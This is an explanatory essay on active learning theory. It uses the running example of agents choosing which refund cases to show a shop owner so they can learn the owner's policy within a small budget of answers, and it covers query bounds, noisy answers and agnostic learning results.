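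Uncertainty sampling does poorly with few labels partly because the uncertainty scores are unreliable, but also because a network trained on so few examples learns little from borderline ones, even when they are identified accurately. Hacohen and colleagues took scores from a network already trained on the full set of labels and used them to choose images for a new network. Choosing the most uncertain images did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling.

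The theory fits refunds imperfectly because it assumes that a label in one region gives no information about the other. With refunds, a reading applies to both regions, so the owner's verdict on an ordinary late request also changes the agents' predictions for late requests with no photo. Agents with a good list of readings can therefore ask informative questions from the start.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a budget counts as small. Hacohen and Weinshall (2023), in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited*, proposed a test called SelectAL. It removes a few typical examples from the labelled set and retrains the model, then does the same with a few unusual examples and a few random ones. Whichever removal hurts accuracy most shows what kind of example to ask for next. In all their experiments, SelectAL moved from typical to random to uncertain examples. Their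 CIFAR-10 results show why:

| Labels | Random | ProbCover | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31.8% | 35.1% | 31.3% |
| 8,000 | 76.0% | 76.1% | 76.5% |
| 30,000 | 87.2% | 87.1% | 88.1% |

However, Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024) tried to replicate SelectAL in *Uncertainty Herding* and got very inconsistent answers about which stage they had reached. SelectAL's test wouldn't work with 20 refund verdicts anyway, because it would remove as few as one approval and one refusal, and the change in accuracy would be mostly chance.

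### Whether the finding held with newer models

Those networks mostly learned from scratch. Pre-trained models start with a lot of information about images or language, and later tests suggest that this shortens the early stage but doesn't eliminate it. Doucet, Estermann and colleagues (2024) found in *Bridging Diversity and Uncertainty in Active learning with Self-Supervised Pre-Training* that it was best to switch early with pre-trained image models. Their rule of thumb is to use TypiClust for about 20 labels per category and then switch to margin sampling.

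Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland's method, UHerding, shifts from coverage to uncertainty sampling by giving more credit for covering cases whose verdicts are uncertain. Early on, all cases look about equally uncertain, so it behaves like a coverage rule. Later, its coverage radius shrinks and it behaves like uncertainty sampling. UHerding beat random selection in all 13 combinations of dataset and budget. With pre-trained features on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, TypiClust was 4.9 points better than random at low budgets and 9.9 points worse at high ones. But entropy sampling, an uncertainty rule, was slightly better than random even at low budgets, so uncertainty rules don't always fail early on.

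The test closest to refunds is *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (Rauch, Wirth and colleagues, 2025), which used ten text-sorting tasks and seven embedding models, five of them large language models. TypiClust most often chose the best first set, up to about 250–300 texts. Core-set selection did consistently worse than random selection. TypiClust's early advantage was largest on a task with 77 categories and marginal on a task with two, even with 50 labels. The advantage usually disappeared within five to ten rounds.

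Approve or refuse is also a two-category task, so typical cases probably won't make the refund agents much more accurate than random doubtful ones would. Following Doucet and colleagues' rule would mean showing 40 typical cases, twice the owner's budget. The better reason to begin with a few typical cases is that they can reveal a verdict no reading predicted on a common kind of request. *DEUCE* (2025) combines diversity with uncertainty starting in the first round, and it estimates uncertainty from a pre-trained language model's predictions. None of these tests measured how well a method learned one person's preferences.

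### Showing several cases at once

An owner may prefer to judge a few cases together over coffee than to answer one every hour. The agents then have to score the batch as a whole. For two cases, the joint information gain is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x_1,x_2) = H[P(v_1,v_2)] - \sum_r P(r)\,H[P(v_1,v_2 \mid r)]$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the verdicts on $x_1$ and $x_2$. Take two late requests from different customers. Each is worth one bit alone, but they split the eight policies in the same way. An owner who never errs approves both or refuses both, so the pair is still worth only one bit. If the agents replace one of them with a prompt request that has no photo, there are four equally likely pairs of verdicts, each leaving two policies, and the pair is worth two bits.

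If the owner errs one time in ten, the two late requests together give 0.74 bits of information, and the mixed pair gives 1.06. The second late request adds some information because it helps catch an error, but a different question adds more.

In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) use this joint score for large pools. They found that taking the cases with the highest individual scores produced redundant batches, which sometimes taught the model less than random ones. BatchBALD builds the batch one case at a time, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible score. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) shows that BatchBALD can still choose similar cases where the answers are noisy. The refund agents have only eight kinds of request, so they can score all 36 possible pairs.

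When the agents show cases in a batch, they can't use the answer to one to choose the next. If the owner refuses a late request, for example, another late request with no photo in the same batch is wasted. Batches of two or three are a reasonable compromise once the agents are choosing by information gain. The opening cases can all go in one batch, since they are chosen for being typical, which doesn't depend on the owner's verdicts.

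### An order of use for about 20 cases

Nobody has tested this exact split, but it fits the evidence for a short opening stage:

1. Use about six questions on typical cases. Four come from the largest doubtful groups and two from different parts of the pool that looks settled. Write down the predicted verdict for each before the owner sees it.
2. Add readings to explain any surprising verdict, and show another typical case or two of the same kind to check them.
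3. Use about ten questions on the cases with the highest joint information gain, normally with no more than one from each group in a batch.
4. Keep the last four or so for random audit cases.

The agents should switch from typical to informative cases once they can reliably predict the verdicts on typical ones. Four correct predictions in a row is a sensible threshold, since an agent guessing between two equally likely verdicts would get all four right only 6% of the time. The four should include at least one approval and one refusal, because an agent that always predicts "approve" will look accurate in a shop where most requests deserve a refund. If two similar-looking requests get different verdicts, the agents should find out which fact separates them before switching, because their measure of similarity probably omits it.

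## How few cases suffice when every answer is right

Whether a budget of 20 cases is enough depends on how many readings the agents have to tell apart and how well the available cases separate them. The theory is clearest when the owner never makes a mistake and one of the listed readings is right. The numbers below assume both, so they are minimums, and wrong answers or missing readings can only raise them.

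### The counting bound

A verdict of approve or refuse has two possible outcomes, so $q$ verdicts can come back in at most $2^q$ different sequences. To be sure of finding the right reading among $N$, the agents need every reading to produce a different sequence. That requires $2^q \ge N$, or

$$q \ge \log_2 N$$

Eight readings therefore need at least three yes-or-no questions, a thousand need ten, and a million need 20, whatever rule selects the questions.

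The shop has eight kinds of request, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible sets of verdicts and at most 256 distinct readings, however many rules the agents write down. If the owner might want any of the 256, the agents have to ask about all eight kinds, because the verdict on one kind never determines the verdict on another. Three questions are enough for the eight policies only because the agents assumed that the owner treats each doubtful thing the same way in every request.

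### Greedy halving

The bound can be reached only if every case splits the remaining readings in half, and the pool may not contain such cases. Greedy halving shows the case that splits the remaining probability most evenly. Maximizing expected information gain selects the same case when verdicts are yes-or-no and always right.

Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, proved that this rule is approximately as good as any other strategy. In the tighter version that Cano and colleagues give, if all $N$ readings are equally likely, then

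$$\text{average questions, greedy} \;\le\; (\ln N + 1) \times \text{average questions, best strategy}$$

Roughly, if the best strategy needs about $k$ questions, some case must remove about $1/k$ of the remaining probability, or that strategy couldn't finish so soon. Greedy halving finds a case at least as good, and removing $1/k$ each time leaves one reading after about $k \ln N$ questions. *Auditing* (2013) proves a similar bound for the worst-case number of questions instead of the average, with a factor of $\ln(N-1) + 1$.

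The factor is loose, at 3.1 for eight readings and 7.9 for a thousand. It would allow nine questions for the eight policies, where greedy halving needs three. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation for Uniform Decision Tree* (Li, Liang and Mussmann, 2019) shows that the factor shrinks as the problem gets harder. If even the best strategy needs about $\sqrt{N}$ questions, greedy halving needs at most a fixed multiple of that number, however long the list.

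Greedy halving can do worse when the probabilities are very unequal. In one example from Cano and colleagues' notes, which can be built with 41 readings whose probabilities run from one half down to about one in two million, the best strategy averages fewer than three questions and greedy halving averages at least ten. Overconfident language models could easily produce a prior like that. Li, Liang and Mussmann describe a simple precaution, which is to raise every probability to at least $1/N^2$ before choosing cases. The ratio of greedy halving's average to the best strategy's then stays within a constant multiple of $\ln N$.

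### A refund limit takes seven questions

Suppose the owner will refund a damaged item without asking for it back if it cost no more than some limit between $0 and $1,000. The owner has never put a figure on the limit but can judge any single item. The agents want to find the limit to within $10. There are 100 ten-dollar bands, and $\log_2 100$ is 6.6, so they need at least seven questions.

Seven cases are also enough. If the owner's limit is $433, the owner refuses a $500 item, approves items at $250 and $375, refuses one at $438, then approves items at $406, $422 and $430. The limit must therefore lie between $430 and $438. Each verdict halves the range because it also settles many other cases. For example, approving a $250 item shows that the owner would approve every cheaper one.

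Choosing cases at random takes far more of them. Suppose each case's price is drawn uniformly from the range, and the agents take the highest approved price as the limit. Their estimate will be more than $10 too low if no case falls in the $10 just below the true limit. With $n$ cases, the chance of that is $0.99^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 299$. Guessing halfway between the highest approval and the lowest refusal would reduce the number of cases needed to about 150, still more than 20 times seven.

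Most refunds in a real shop are for small amounts, so the agents should sort the logged requests by price and use each verdict to halve the number of undecided requests instead of the price range. Seven verdicts then leave fewer than 1% of requests undecided, however the prices are spread.

### One exception can take a hundred

Now suppose the shop receives 100 equally common kinds of request, and the owner would refund all of them except possibly one, such as worn swimwear. One reading is "refund everything", and each of the other 100 makes a different single exception. With 101 readings, the counting bound is again seven.

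This time the agents can't come close to it. A question about swimwear separates one reading from the other 100, so an approval removes only that one. The expected information gain from the first question is 0.08 bits, compared with one bit for the price limit. In the worst case, the agents have to ask about all 100 kinds, whatever order they choose. If they know that there is an exception, the worst case is 99 questions.

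Even if the agents accept a 5% chance of missing the exception, they must still ask about 95 different kinds. With random requests, which can repeat a kind, they would need 299, by the same calculation as before. Choosing the cases reduces the number of questions by about two-thirds here, compared with nearly 98% for the price limit.

The gap widens as the owner gets stricter about errors. In the table, the random cases meet the target with 95% confidence, and the chosen cases always meet it.

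| Target error | A limit, random cases | A limit, chosen cases | An exception covering that share, chosen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4 | 10 |
| 1% | 299 | 7 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 | 1,000 |

A rule that sounds simple can also have exceptions that are hard to find. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two conditions that carries over to refunds. Suppose the owner approves a request only if the customer has spent at least $X$ in the shop and the item costs at most $Y$. If bigger spenders in the log always bought more expensive items, then for every request, some choice of $X$ and $Y$ approves it and refuses all the others. An agent that doesn't know $X$ or $Y$ may therefore have to ask about every request in the log.

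### The star number

The star number measures how many different cases could each be the only exception to a reading. It is the largest number $s$ for which there are cases $x_1, \dots, x_s$ and readings $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_s$ such that each $h_i$ disagrees with $h_0$ on $x_i$ and agrees with it on the other $s-1$ cases. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) describes each disagreement as a "surgical edit" to $h_0$.

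The eight refund policies have a star number of 3, and the 101 readings with at most one exception have a star number of 100. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) gives the star numbers of some infinite families. A limit has a star number of 2, because moving it slightly can change the verdict on just the item below it or just the item above it, but changing the verdict on an item further away also changes the verdict on a nearer one. An interval, such as "refuse items priced between these two amounts", has an infinite star number, because it can be narrow enough to contain any single price and no others.

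Their main result for error-free verdicts covers any family of readings. If $\varepsilon$ is the target error, the number of questions needed in the worst case satisfies

$$\min\{s,\, 1/\varepsilon\} \;\lesssim\; \text{questions} \;\lesssim\; s \,\ln(1/\varepsilon)$$

where $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". For an infinite family, this leaves two possibilities. If the star number is finite, the error falls exponentially: a fixed number of extra questions halves it, then halves it again. If the star number is infinite, the agents need about $1/\varepsilon$ questions, so halving the error takes twice as many. Random cases have the same dependence on the error, which means that careful selection gains little.

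A modest assumption can move a problem from the slow group to the fast one. If the owner's interval always covers at least 10% of the price range, the star number drops from infinity to between 20 and 22. The $1/\varepsilon$ in the lower bound also shows that the agents needn't look for exceptions smaller than the error they can accept. But that error counts every request equally, so the agents should still ask about rare kinds of requests with high stakes, such as those involving a product that injured someone.

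The teaching dimension explains why cleverer questions don't help. It is the number of verdicts that someone who already knows the right reading would need to prove it to a listener who knows the list of possible readings. Two verdicts, one just below a price limit and one just above it, prove the limit to within a few dollars. But even the owner would need a verdict on each of the 100 kinds to prove that none is an exception. Hanneke and Yang show that the teaching dimension equals the star number for the hardest pool and reading.

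Proving that a reading is good is harder than finding it. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, explains that many of the discouraging results disappear if the agents only have to reach a good reading, not know that it is good. Agents that begin with "refund everything" may be right before they ask anything, and they use most of the 100 questions to make sure. If the owner does refuse requests in a price interval that covers a fifth of all requests, about five random questions will turn up a refusal. Two searches like the one for the price limit then find the ends of the interval.

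Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) show in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* that if the owner refuses a share $p$ of requests, it takes about $1/p$ questions to find the first refusal. They also show, for the weighted rules they study, that having a few known examples of the rare verdict makes this search unnecessary. The opening question about which refund the owner most regrets could therefore save about 100 others if refunds of that kind make up 1% of requests.

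One example doesn't determine the whole rule. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) proves that, for some problems, one question is enough to find an example but learning the full rule takes many. An owner who regrets refunding worn swimwear may or may not regret refunding worn shoes.

### What invented cases can add

So far, the agents could choose cases only from the pool. In *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, Wang and Dughmi (2026) study how much agents gain if they can also synthesise any case they like. The gain depends on the shape of the rule.

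Suppose the owner refuses a request when a weighted total of its price and days late passes some limit. On a chart of price against days late, this rule is a straight line separating approvals from refusals. Suppose also that the logged requests lie on a curve that bulges outward, from cheap items returned very late to expensive items returned promptly. A straight line can separate any one of these requests from all the others, so the agents may have to ask about every request, just as with the hidden exception.

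With synthesised cases, the number of questions falls to about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. If the owner's rule is a straight line and they approve two cases, they also approve everything between the two on the chart, and the same goes for refusals. No request on the bulging curve lies between others, so the verdict on one doesn't settle the verdict on another. Synthesised cases can lie outside the curve with many real requests between them, and Wang and Dughmi's method uses this.

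1. Find a centre point for the undecided requests. Any straight line through it has at least a third of them on each side.
2. Draw a box around the requests, scaled so that the centre point is in the middle, and ask about its four corners. If three corners get the same verdict, so does every request in the triangle between them, which is at least a third of the total.
3. Otherwise, two neighbouring corners get one verdict and the opposite two get the other. Ask about the centre and the midpoints of the two sides that join unlike corners. Cases with matching verdicts then surround a fixed share of the requests.
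4. Repeat with the requests that are still undecided.

Each round takes at most seven questions and settles at least a twelfth of the remaining requests. For 2,000 requests, that guarantees finishing only after about 600 questions, which is too many to ask an owner. The counting bound for the same problem is 22 questions, since a straight line can divide 2,000 points in about four million ways. The proof is more useful for showing that a log ten times as long adds a fixed number of questions instead of multiplying them by ten. Black and colleagues cite a more elaborate method that works with any number of features $d$ and takes about $d \ln n$ questions for $n$ requests, ignoring smaller factors.

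Synthesised cases don't help with intervals, because a made-up price is still one price, which falls either inside the owner's interval or outside it. The earlier rule about spending and price is much easier to learn because its two conditions concern different things. The agents can invent a very cheap item and vary only the customer's past spending until they find $X$, then invent a very big spender and vary only the price until they find $Y$. With 2,000 possible values for each, that takes about 22 questions instead of up to 2,000.

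Diakonikolas and colleagues study rules that weigh many features, assuming that the features follow a bell curve. They find that when refusals are rare, agents that can invent cases need far fewer verdicts than agents limited to a pool of realistic size. With $d$ features and a refusal rate of $p$, agents limited to such a pool need on the order of $d/p$ verdicts, because one refusal reveals little about where to find the next. Agents that can invent cases need about $1/p + d$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten features and 1% refusals, that means a few hundred verdicts at most, compared with roughly 1,000 for agents limited to a pool.

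The corners of Wang and Dughmi's box are extreme by design, though, and the owner may struggle to judge a case like a $2 mug returned a year late.

Nobody yet knows in general when invented cases bring the fast rate. A teaching dimension that allows invented cases is too optimistic a predictor. Wang and Dughmi construct a family of readings in which two invented cases would prove any reading to someone who doubted it, but a learner that doesn't already know the answer still needs many questions to find it.

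### Comparisons and questions about groups

The agents can also ask the principal to compare cases. *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) studies learners that can ask which of two cases deserves approval more, as well as ask for a verdict on a single case.

Comparisons solve the problem of the bulging curve without any invented cases. Along the curve, the owner's reluctance to refund rises to a single peak and then falls, so the agents can tell which side the peak is on by asking which of two neighbouring requests the owner would be more reluctant to refund. They can find the peak among 2,000 requests with about 11 comparisons, and one verdict on that request shows whether the owner would refuse any. If so, the refusals form one stretch around the peak, and the agents can find its ends with about 20 more questions. The total is just over 30 questions, instead of up to 2,000.

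With three or more features, comparisons can fail, and the worst case returns to about $1/\varepsilon$ questions. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) shows that sets of cases where comparisons fail are extremely rare under mild conditions on how the cases are spread. Comparisons don't help with the swimwear exception, though, because knowing that the owner would rather refund a lamp than a mug doesn't help predict the decision on swimwear.

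Questions about groups help there. In *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024), a region query is a question about whether one verdict fits every case in a group, such as "Would you approve all of these?" The agents could ask this about 50 of the 100 kinds of request. If the owner says no, the exception is among those 50; if yes, it is among the other 50 or doesn't exist. Halving the group each time takes seven questions, which matches the counting bound.

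The weakness is that the owner has to think of the exception while answering. Someone asked to approve 50 kinds of refund at once may well say yes and forget swimwear, as they did when they wrote the instruction. It is safer to show ten short, concrete requests on one screen and ask the owner to mark any they would refuse. Ten screens cover all 100 kinds, and the owner still sees each one.

### A few dials or many exceptions

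The number of readings is therefore a poor guide to how many cases the agents need. In principle, 20 error-free verdicts can pick out one reading from a million, but they have only a one-in-five chance of finding a single exception among 100 equally common kinds of case. The number needed depends more on whether the owner's intent works like a few dials whose settings must be found or like a list of separate exceptions.

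Dials take few questions to learn, even when there are several. The shop's three doubtful things take three questions, and the price limit takes seven. If the owner's real return window is somewhere between 30 and 60 days, four more questions find it to within two days. That makes 14, which leaves six of the 20 for other uses. This works only if the agents can vary one thing at a time and the dials don't affect one another. If the owner allows more days for cheap items than for expensive ones, for example, the rule takes more questions to learn.

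Not knowing which feature matters adds relatively few questions. Black and colleagues consider a rule that sets a limit on one of $D$ known features, where the learner doesn't know which one. Searching each feature separately takes about $D \log_2 n$ questions for a pool of $n$ requests. Their method uses each answer in all the searches and needs only about $D + \log_2 n$ questions, all about real cases. For 20 features and 2,000 requests, that is 31 questions instead of 220, up to a constant factor.

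When the agents suspect exceptions, they should try to find a shared rule behind them before they start asking. For example, a single rule about hygiene covers "no refunds on worn swimwear", "no refunds on opened cosmetics" and "no refunds on used earphones", so a verdict on any of them is evidence about the others. If the owner's exceptions have nothing in common, no selection rule will find most of them in 20 cases, and the agents would do better to send the owner the first request of each new kind as it arrives.

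## How many more are needed when answers or readings are wrong

Those counts assume no errors, but three things can go wrong with real owners. A random slip, such as a mis-tap on a phone, is a wrong answer that the owner would probably get right if asked again. A persistent error recurs whenever the agents show the same case, perhaps because the owner always misreads one phrase in it. The third problem is that the owner answers correctly and consistently but no reading on the list fits, as with the owner who refunds late mugs and refuses late coats. The agents can't tell these problems apart at first, because in each one the best reading fails to predict a verdict. Each calls for a different response, and some take far more questions than others.

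### Random slips

The search for a refund limit between $0 and $1,000 takes seven questions when every answer is right. If the owner answers wrongly one time in ten, the chance that all seven answers are right is $0.9^7$, or 48%. A single wrong answer can make the result far too high or too low, because the search never goes back to a range it has discarded. If an owner with a limit of $433 refuses a $250 refund by mistake, they will approve every refund the agents ask about afterwards, and the agents will settle on a limit just under $250.

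The simplest repair is to ask each question five times and take the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five answers are, which has probability

$$10 \times 0.1^3 \times 0.9^2 + 5 \times 0.1^4 \times 0.9 + 0.1^5 = 0.0086$$

Over seven steps, the chance of any wrong step falls to about 6%. This takes 35 questions, but the agents can move to the next step as soon as three answers agree, which lowers the average to 23 without changing any result.

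| Method | Final range | Most questions | Average | Chance of a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps, asked once | $8 | 7 | 7 | 52% |
| 7 steps, best of three | $8 | 21 | 15 | 18% |
| 7 steps, best of five | $8 | 35 | 23 | 6% |
| 4 steps, best of five | $63 | 20 | 13 | 3% |

An owner who can give 50 answers can use the third row and have at least 15 left. With only 20, the last row is the better choice, because a rough limit that is almost certainly right is more useful than a precise one that may be off by hundreds of dollars.

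Majority voting also uses more questions than necessary. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) notes that methods for searching with random errors usually keep a weight for every possible limit and ask the most informative question. This combines Bayes' rule with the selection rules already described. Each answer from this owner carries at most 0.53 bits of information instead of one, so with 100 equally likely ten-dollar bands, no method can reach a 6% error with fewer than about 11 questions on average. Random slips therefore raise the minimum from seven questions to about 11, well below the 35 that majority voting needs.

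Asking about the same case twice can also provide evidence that one answer can't. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) puts every chosen case to the person twice. Suppose half the readings give a lost parcel a 90% chance of approval and half give it 10%, while another, unlikely reading is that the owner has no settled view and is equally likely to approve or refuse. A single approval is no evidence for or against the unlikely reading, because the other readings taken together also give approval a 50% chance. But two answers have a 50% chance of contradicting each other if the owner is undecided and only an 18% chance otherwise, so a contradiction makes the unlikely reading nearly three times as plausible relative to the rest.

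All of this requires the owner to judge each repeated case afresh. An owner who remembers refusing the mirror an hour ago will probably refuse it again to be consistent, and the second answer then adds no information. The agents should space the repeats out and change details that don't matter, such as the customer's name.

### Errors that come back

Suppose instead that the owner always misjudges certain products. The $250 item is a mirror, and the owner refuses it because they wrongly believe it cost the shop twice as much as it did. If the agents ask about the mirror five times, the owner refuses it five times. If one product in ten causes such a mistake, the seven-step search still succeeds only 48% of the time, however often the agents repeat each question.

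Repeated answers make the error worse if the agents treat them as independent. If the agents assume that one answer in ten is a slip, each refusal multiplies the odds of a limit below $250 by nine, and five refusals multiply them by 59,049. The agents then become almost certain that the limit is below $250, which is false.

They should vary the case instead. Asking about five different products priced close to $250 brings the chance of a wrong majority back to 0.9%, provided that a mistake about one product doesn't make a mistake about another more likely. The agents lose a little precision because the prices won't be identical. Price and Zhou build the same precaution into their algorithm, which draws its questions from a group of informative cases because errors in their setting may fall on exactly the case most worth asking about.

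Changing the product won't help if the owner has misread a phrase that appears in every question. Someone who takes "34 days after delivery" to mean 34 days after the order will make the same mistake about lamps, mugs and coats. The wording has to change instead, for example by giving both dates or by asking which of two requests deserves a refund more. With 20 answers, the agents can't do this for every question, but they can do it for the one or two verdicts that rule out the most possibilities, which in a price search are the first ones.

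### When the owner is right and the list is wrong

An owner who gave a surprising verdict by mistake will change it on hearing what the mirror cost. If the owner stands by the verdict, the agents' list lacks a reading, and the best response is to add it. Theory can quantify the loss from continuing without it.

The number of extra questions depends partly on the diameter of the list, which is the largest number of cases on which any two readings differ. The strictest and most generous refund policies differ on all seven doubtful kinds of request, so the diameter is seven. If the owner's verdict depends only on the kind, the agents can ask about all seven and record the answers, whether or not any policy on the list fits them. To allow for slips, they can ask about each kind up to three times and take the majority answer. This requires at most 21 questions, which is within a limit of 50 answers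 but one over a limit of 20.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of memory in a general method. Its learner combines the best-fitting reading with a record of every verdict it has received. Cases are drawn at random, and the same case always gets the same answer. For readings of a given complexity, the number of answers needed grows roughly as $K^{1/3}/\varepsilon$, where $K$ is the diameter and $\varepsilon$ is the target error above the best reading's own error. If there is no limit to the number of cases on which two readings can differ, it can grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ can take four times as many answers.

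Their proof that this is hard uses a large number of rare cases, of which the person approves slightly more or slightly fewer than half. A verdict on one case gives almost no information about the next. Refunds could be like this if the owner decides every unusual request on its merits and the agents have only two readings, "refund unusual requests" and "refuse them". It takes about 270 answers to distinguish, with 95% confidence, an owner who approves 55% of these requests from one who approves 45%. Twenty answers are enough only if the owner decides at least two-thirds of the requests the same way, and 50 are enough if the owner decides about 62% the same way.

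### The most informative cases are often the least reliable

The calculations for the refund limit used the same slip rate for every question, but the rate probably rises as the price gets closer to the limit. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, call most selection strategies noise-seeking because the cases that best separate one verdict from the other are typically the ones people answer least consistently.

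Suppose the owner has a 73% chance of answering correctly about an item $10 from the limit, and this chance rises with distance from the limit along the curve $\sigma$ used for weighted readings. The search for a $433 limit then runs as follows.

| Item | Distance from limit | Right when asked once | Right majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $67 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| $250 | $183 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
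| $375 | $58 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| $438 | $5 | 62% | 72% |
| $406 | $27 | 94% | 99.8% |
| $422 | $11 | 75% | 90% |
| $430 | $3 | 57% | 64% |

All seven answers are right only 25% of the time, compared with 48% when the slip rate is constant. The agents would need about 120 answers to the last question for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

Errors close to the limit do little harm. If the owner wrongly approves the $438 item and answers correctly afterwards, the agents end up with a limit between $438 and $445, at most $12 too high. A wrong answer on the $250 item would make the limit wrong by more than $180. The repeats should therefore go to the early questions, and the search should end once the owner starts to hesitate or contradict earlier answers. Four or five questions may be enough.

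Balcan and colleagues worried more about errors that follow no pattern. A single persistent mistake about the $500 item sends the search into the wrong half, even if the owner is right about every other product. They asked whether a learner could be as fast as binary search without assuming anything about where errors come from.

### The A² algorithm

*Agnostic Active Learning* introduced A², short for Agnostic Active, which it describes as the first method to work under arbitrary errors. The rule of asking wherever two surviving readings differ drops a reading after one wrong prediction. A² modifies this rule by dropping a reading only after it has done clearly worse than another over a whole sample.

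1. Find the disputed requests, meaning those on which at least two surviving readings predict different verdicts.
2. Draw some of them at random and ask the owner.
3. For each reading, calculate a lower and an upper bound on its error rate among disputed requests.
4. Drop any reading whose lower bound is higher than some other reading's upper bound.
5. If this has cut the share of disputed requests by half, start again with fresh cases. Otherwise, draw a larger sample.
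6. Stop when the remaining uncertainty about the error, multiplied by the share of requests still in dispute, is below the target $\varepsilon$.

The random draw in step 2 is essential when no reading fits every verdict, because the best available reading for the requests the shop actually gets may still do badly on a selectively chosen set of cases. If some reading does fit every verdict, the agents can pick their questions any way they like, since one wrong prediction is enough to rule a reading out. A² can ignore the undisputed requests because the surviving readings all make the same mistakes on them.

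Let $\eta$ be the best reading's error rate, counting the owner's slips as errors. For a price limit, Balcan and colleagues prove that if $\eta$ is below $\varepsilon/16$, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, much as in binary search. If $\eta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the number grows roughly as $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$. They also show that A² never needs many more answers than a standard method using random cases.

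An owner who slips one time in ten is in the second group, since $\eta$ is at least 10% even for the right reading. A standard bound for eight readings at 95% confidence guarantees only that each estimated error rate is within 38 percentage points of the true rate after 20 random verdicts, and within 24 after 50. If the owner overlooks all three problems and the doubtful requests are as common as in the earlier log, A² would on average have cut the list from eight policies to four after 50 answers. If the errors are random slips, asking three well-chosen questions up to five times each finds the right policy 97% of the time.

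*Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) likewise argues that this approach needs many labels because it chooses questions conservatively. For 20 or 50 verdicts, A² is mainly useful as a reminder to draw some questions at random from the disputed requests.

### The disagreement coefficient

A² saves questions only if the disputed requests become rare as the bad readings drop out. The disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures whether they do. Call two readings "within $r$" of each other if they differ on at most a share $r$ of requests, and let $h^*$ be the best reading. Then

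$$\theta = \sup_{r > r_0} \frac{\Pr\big[\text{some reading within } r \text{ of } h^* \text{ disagrees with } h^* \text{ on a random request}\big]}{r}$$

where $r_0$ is the smallest distance that matters, usually about $\eta + \varepsilon$.

For a price limit, the readings within 15% of the best one move the limit past at most 15% of requests in either direction. On 30% of requests, at least one of these readings differs from the best one, so $\theta$ is 2. A shop might instead have 20 equally common kinds of request, at most one of which is an exception. Each "refund all but one kind" reading differs from "refund everything" on only 5% of requests, but for every request, one of these readings gives a different answer. With $r_0$ at 15%, $\theta$ is 1/0.15, or about 6.7.

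Bounds on the number of questions that methods like A² need generally include a factor of $\theta$. Getting close to the right reading settles most requests if $\theta$ is small, but if it is large, the agents may know that their reading is nearly right and still have to check requests of every kind.

### Kääriäinen's lower bound

In 2006, Kääriäinen proved that no selection rule can escape the $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ growth. In the form that Price and Zhou give, any strategy needs, up to a constant factor, at least

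$$d\,\frac{\eta^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

answers in the worst case. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the readings include every possible combination of verdicts. It is 1 for a price limit and 3 for the eight policies, which can treat lateness, missing photos and frequent refunds in any combination.

A rough argument shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the owner is close to undecided about one group of requests and perfectly predictable about the rest. If that group makes up a share $2\eta$ of all requests, any reading gets about half of it wrong, for an overall error near $\eta$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reading, the agents must estimate the owner's leaning within the group to within about $\varepsilon/\eta$. Because the owner's answers there are close to coin flips, this takes about $(\eta/\varepsilon)^2$ answers, whichever requests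 from the group the agents ask about.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, report that Kääriäinen found the same $1/\varepsilon^2$ growth when the owner never slips but the right reading is missing, even with only two readings. Richer questions, such as those about whole groups of requests, don't remove the difficulty. *Active Classification with Few Queries under Misspecification* shows that even with its more powerful questions, problems with a single exception need at least about $1/\varepsilon$ queries under arbitrary errors.

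### Why choosing still beats random sampling

These results left open whether choosing cases always helps when no reading fits. If $\theta$ was large, the guarantees gave no better growth than random sampling. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, settled the question with a method whose leading term doesn't contain $\theta$ at all:

$$\underbrace{d\,\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{random cases}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{d\,\frac{\eta^2}{\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{chosen cases}}$$

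The second expression is always smaller, by a factor proportional to the best reading's error rate, and it matches Kääriäinen's lower bound. It is smaller because only a share $2\eta$ of randomly drawn requests fall in the undecided group, so most random questions are wasted, while agents that have located the group can limit their questions to it. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes the method as adaptively isolating the regions where answers vary.

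For the eight policies and an $\eta$ of 10%, the leading terms give the following error above that of the best reading.

| Answers | Random cases | Chosen cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 4% |
| 50 | 8% | 2% |

These figures leave out constant factors, lower-order terms, and the extra answers needed to reach a stated confidence, so they show how the error scales but can't be used to decide how many questions to ask. The constants can be very large. For example, under the bound for random sampling that Balcan and colleagues use in their analysis, finding a price limit to within 5% with 95% confidence would require about 390,000 answers.

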